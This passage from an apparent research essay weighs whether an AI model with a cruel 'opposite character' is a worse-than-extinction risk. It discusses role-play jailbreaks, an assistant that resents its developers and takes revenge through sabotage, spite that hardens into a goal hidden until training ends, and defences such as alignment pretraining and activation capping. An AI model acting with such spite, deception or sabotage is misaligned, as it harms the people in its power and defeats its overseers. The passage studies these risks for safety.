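Characters adopted in conversation can also fade. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it readily gave unethical information. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the model's activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport.

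Reflection might also remove cruelty if the argument in *Suffering is bad* (Gularte 2023) is correct. Gularte argues that nobody can value their own suffering for its own sake without changing it, because welcoming it makes it less awful and therefore a different experience. Fully understanding someone else's suffering requires representing that same experience from the inside, so nobody who does this can value it for its own sake either. On this view, a sadist who fully understood its victims would have to oppose their suffering.

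Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little protection. A sadist can want others to suffer without fully understanding suffering, as human sadists presumably do. An AI system without experiences of its own couldn't represent what suffering feels like, but it could still learn which treatment makes people scream and aim for more of it.

Finally, a cruel character doesn't search systematically for the worst outcome. It may focus on favorite victims, get bored, or spend its time making speeches. This limits how bad its world would be, but that world could still be far worse than extinction for the people in it. However, an assistant that is openly cruel to its early users probably won't gain enough power to create such a world.

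### The case that the risk is real

Unlike the negated objective, which depends on an accurate V, cruelty doesn't require a complete model of human value. A torturer only needs to know what hurts. Statman argues that people can be cruel without properly understanding their victims' moral standing, and a model trained on medical textbooks, memoirs and novels has far more information about pain than most torturers do.

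An opposite character would be patterned on human minds, in which conditional cruelty is much more common than the unconditional kind. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a short questionnaire on dark traits designed by Moshagen and colleagues. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. Some of these people were surely joking or thinking of one particular person, and agreeing with a statement is different from torturing someone. Still, the wish for certain people to suffer is common enough that the training data of any network trained on human writing will contain many thousands of examples of it, often with a justification.

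The justification matters because a character that sees itself as righteous may have fewer doubts than one that sees itself as evil. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior in AI assistants to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. In one scenario they describe, a network models the Assistant as having many human traits, so it may also model the Assistant as believing that people have mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to work without consent. The Assistant could then resent its developer, or humanity, and take revenge through sabotage. This would be vengefulness in the Center's sense, and it could begin with a decent character. Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

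Human experience is only partly reassuring about whether people with dark traits gain power. They often hide these traits, and some are charming. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the rate of psychopathy at about 4.5 percent among adults in general and about 12.9 percent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. But psychopathy often comes with impulsiveness, which makes it harder to keep a powerful position. Developers can also test an AI system thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which employers can't do with job candidates.

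A cruel motive could also become more stable as a system becomes more capable. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to protect them, which makes preferences likely to outlast other habits. In one of their scenarios, a network picks up loosely connected motives early in training, such as harming others in certain circumstances, and these later "crystallize" into a coherent goal. By then, the system understands training well enough to behave nicely until it ends. It is unclear whether early motives matter this much. The final goal may depend only on what training rewards and what networks learn most easily, in which case early cruelty would not affect it.

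Good characters can be made more robust than the motives in the trading-ship experiment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to undo them. Bad traits could probably become this robust too. For example, a reward that favored harming rivals might entrench spite.

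The Center acknowledges that this work is uncertain. *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls it "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. If a future AI were a perfectly rational maximizer, its goal, beliefs and decision theory would determine everything it did, so its personality would have no further effect. Heavy training might also give systems the same tendencies whatever character they started with, or give them characters too alien for human psychology to describe. Taylor is unsure whether findings about current models will transfer to such systems, and Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can make a misaligned AI less spiteful.

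### Probability times severity

We can compare the two risks without knowing either probability. Let *p*_c be the probability that an opposite character brings about an outcome worse than extinction, and *s*_c the average distance of such outcomes below extinction. Let *p*_n and *s*_n be the same quantities for a negated objective. Each risk contributes its probability times its severity, so the character contributes more when

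*p*_c / *p*_n > *s*_n / *s*_c

If the negated objective's outcome is some number of times worse, the opposite character has to be more than that many times as likely. With the earlier values of −50 for subjugation and −1,000 for the worst suffering, a tyrant who subjugates everyone has to be more than 20 times as likely as a minimizer that causes the worst suffering. A sadist who also causes the worst suffering only has to be more likely than the minimizer.

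The real gap in severity could be much larger than a factor of 20. Suppose a sadist is satisfied with tormenting the population of one planet, while a minimizer does the same on a billion planets. The sadist would then have to be more than a billion times as likely as the minimizer to account for more expected suffering, and even more likely than that if the minimizer also designs minds that can suffer more intensely than ours.

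But *s*_c is an average over many characters, and a few insatiable ones could dominate it. Say that a share *a* of the characters that succeed would create as much suffering as the minimizer. Then *s*_c is at least *a* × *s*_n, whatever the rest do, and the character contributes more whenever

*a* × *p*_c > *p*_n

So insatiable sadists only need to be more likely than minimizers. A human sadist has one body, needs sleep and eventually dies, whereas an AI character can run as a million copies at once. Even if each copy had only a modest appetite for cruelty, their combined appetite could be close to insatiable.

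For systems built like today's chatbots, the opposite character probably contributes more to the risk of outcomes worse than extinction than the negated objective does. The deployed network usually contains no score to negate, which keeps *p*_n very low, but it does contain what it needs to produce a sadistic character. The negated objective could contribute more for an agent built around an explicit and accurate measure of human welfare.

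### Keeping the Assistant far from cruelty

Developers can't apply Yudkowsky's separation principle to characters by leaving out cruelty, because a pretrained language model already knows what cruelty is. A good assistant also needs that knowledge to detect abuse, comfort a victim or recognize the intent behind a torturer's request.

Developers can still try to make it harder to shift a model from its default character to a cruel one, for example so that the shift takes more training examples or a longer conversation. With many current models the shift is uncomfortably easy, given how few questionnaire items it took to instill dark traits.

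The risk also depends on which other characters the assistant could easily slip into. The Center on Long-Term Risk would rather have a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people than one that is malicious. On this view, an assistant most likely to fail through laziness or carelessness is safer than one most likely to fail by seeking revenge, even if both fail equally often.

Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce spite by selecting models by their absolute performance instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering out human demonstrations of spite. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behavior and penalize it there. However, an AI sometimes ought to punish, because others will exploit one that never does, and nobody has a reliable test for distinguishing fair deterrence from spite. Macé and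 colleagues expect the exploitation problem to be fairly small, since rivals may not know how spiteful an AI is, but they consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

### Good role models and filtered text

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for when AI agents behave badly because their training text depicts AIs behaving badly. Developers could remove such text, or add stories and articles about AIs that behave well.

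Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They tested each model on thousands of dilemmas with one aligned and one misaligned choice, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations from one set of questions but not the other. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

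| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped much more than filtering, although they made up about 1 percent of the text. The difference persisted after all the models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples lowered average ability by 2 to 4 points.

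The documents often described an AI that considered the bad action and decided against it. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in such situations. After post-training, even the model with extra documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned more clearly what to avoid. So training on descriptions of bad conduct can make a model safer. This is reassuring, because removing every description of cruelty would mean removing much of history, law and literature.

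These results are weaker evidence about cruelty than about the dangers the test questions covered, such as deception and power-seeking. The models were small, and the questions were multiple choice. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples didn't protect models against emergent misalignment, the best-studied way for an opposite character to appear.

Later work on training with documents has had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, before training them on examples of good behavior. This substantially reduced harmful actions by AI agents. Two models trained on the same examples could acquire different values, depending on which principles the documents described. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to stop reward hacking from making a model broadly misaligned by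 using about 56,000 documents that described the hacking as compatible with good behavior, but this did not prevent the misalignment.

In the trading-ship experiment, documents worked poorly for rules that the later examples never demonstrated. They raised one model's rate of following two such rules from 19 to 53 percent and another's from 26 to 37 percent. The benefit shrank further when Baines and colleagues removed demonstrations of these rules from the documents and left only descriptions. Reinforcement learning also led some models to quote the charter in their reasoning and then choose the profitable ship anyway.

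These weaknesses matter a great deal for hyperexistential risk. Developers can show a model thousands of examples of kindness to customers, but they can't give it unchecked power over everyone and see how it behaves. They have to rely on its character carrying over to a situation it has only read about. However, Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than the ones they tested.

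### Activation capping

Another substitute acts on the finished model. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis for activation capping, which stops the network's activations from moving too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the Assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and *v* has length 1. If the measured value is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the value up to 5. Ordinary steering pushes all the time, whereas capping acts only when the model has drifted.

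The researchers set τ from 912,000 responses by models playing the Assistant and other characters. The best setting was the 25th percentile, which is roughly the Assistant's own average. They capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, then tried 1,100 prompts that use role-play to get harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also helped in long conversations. Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts without the cap, but recognized them as signs of serious distress with it.

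Without capping, the role-play prompts worked between 65 and 89 percent of the time across the three models in the wider study. Cutting such rates by 60 percent would still leave about a quarter to a third of attempts successful. Lu and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or any of the most capable systems.

For separation, the bigger limitation is that the axis measures distance from the Assistant, not cruelty. The cap therefore restrains the model from playing an angel as much as a demon. That restriction is reasonable for safety, but a cruel character might still stay within the cap. Evaluators and examiners are close to the Assistant on the axis, and a calm, methodical official who inflicts endless punishments could resemble them more than it resembles a demon. If further training makes the Assistant cruel, a newly computed axis would have the cruel version as its default, and the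 cap would hold the model there.

Capping also makes a sign error possible again in the deployed model. If a programmer accidentally replaced *v* with −*v*, the formula would push the activations away from the Assistant whenever they came too close. Judging by Lu and colleagues' experiments with steering models in that direction, the model would probably invent a life story or write mystical poetry, and users would quickly notice.
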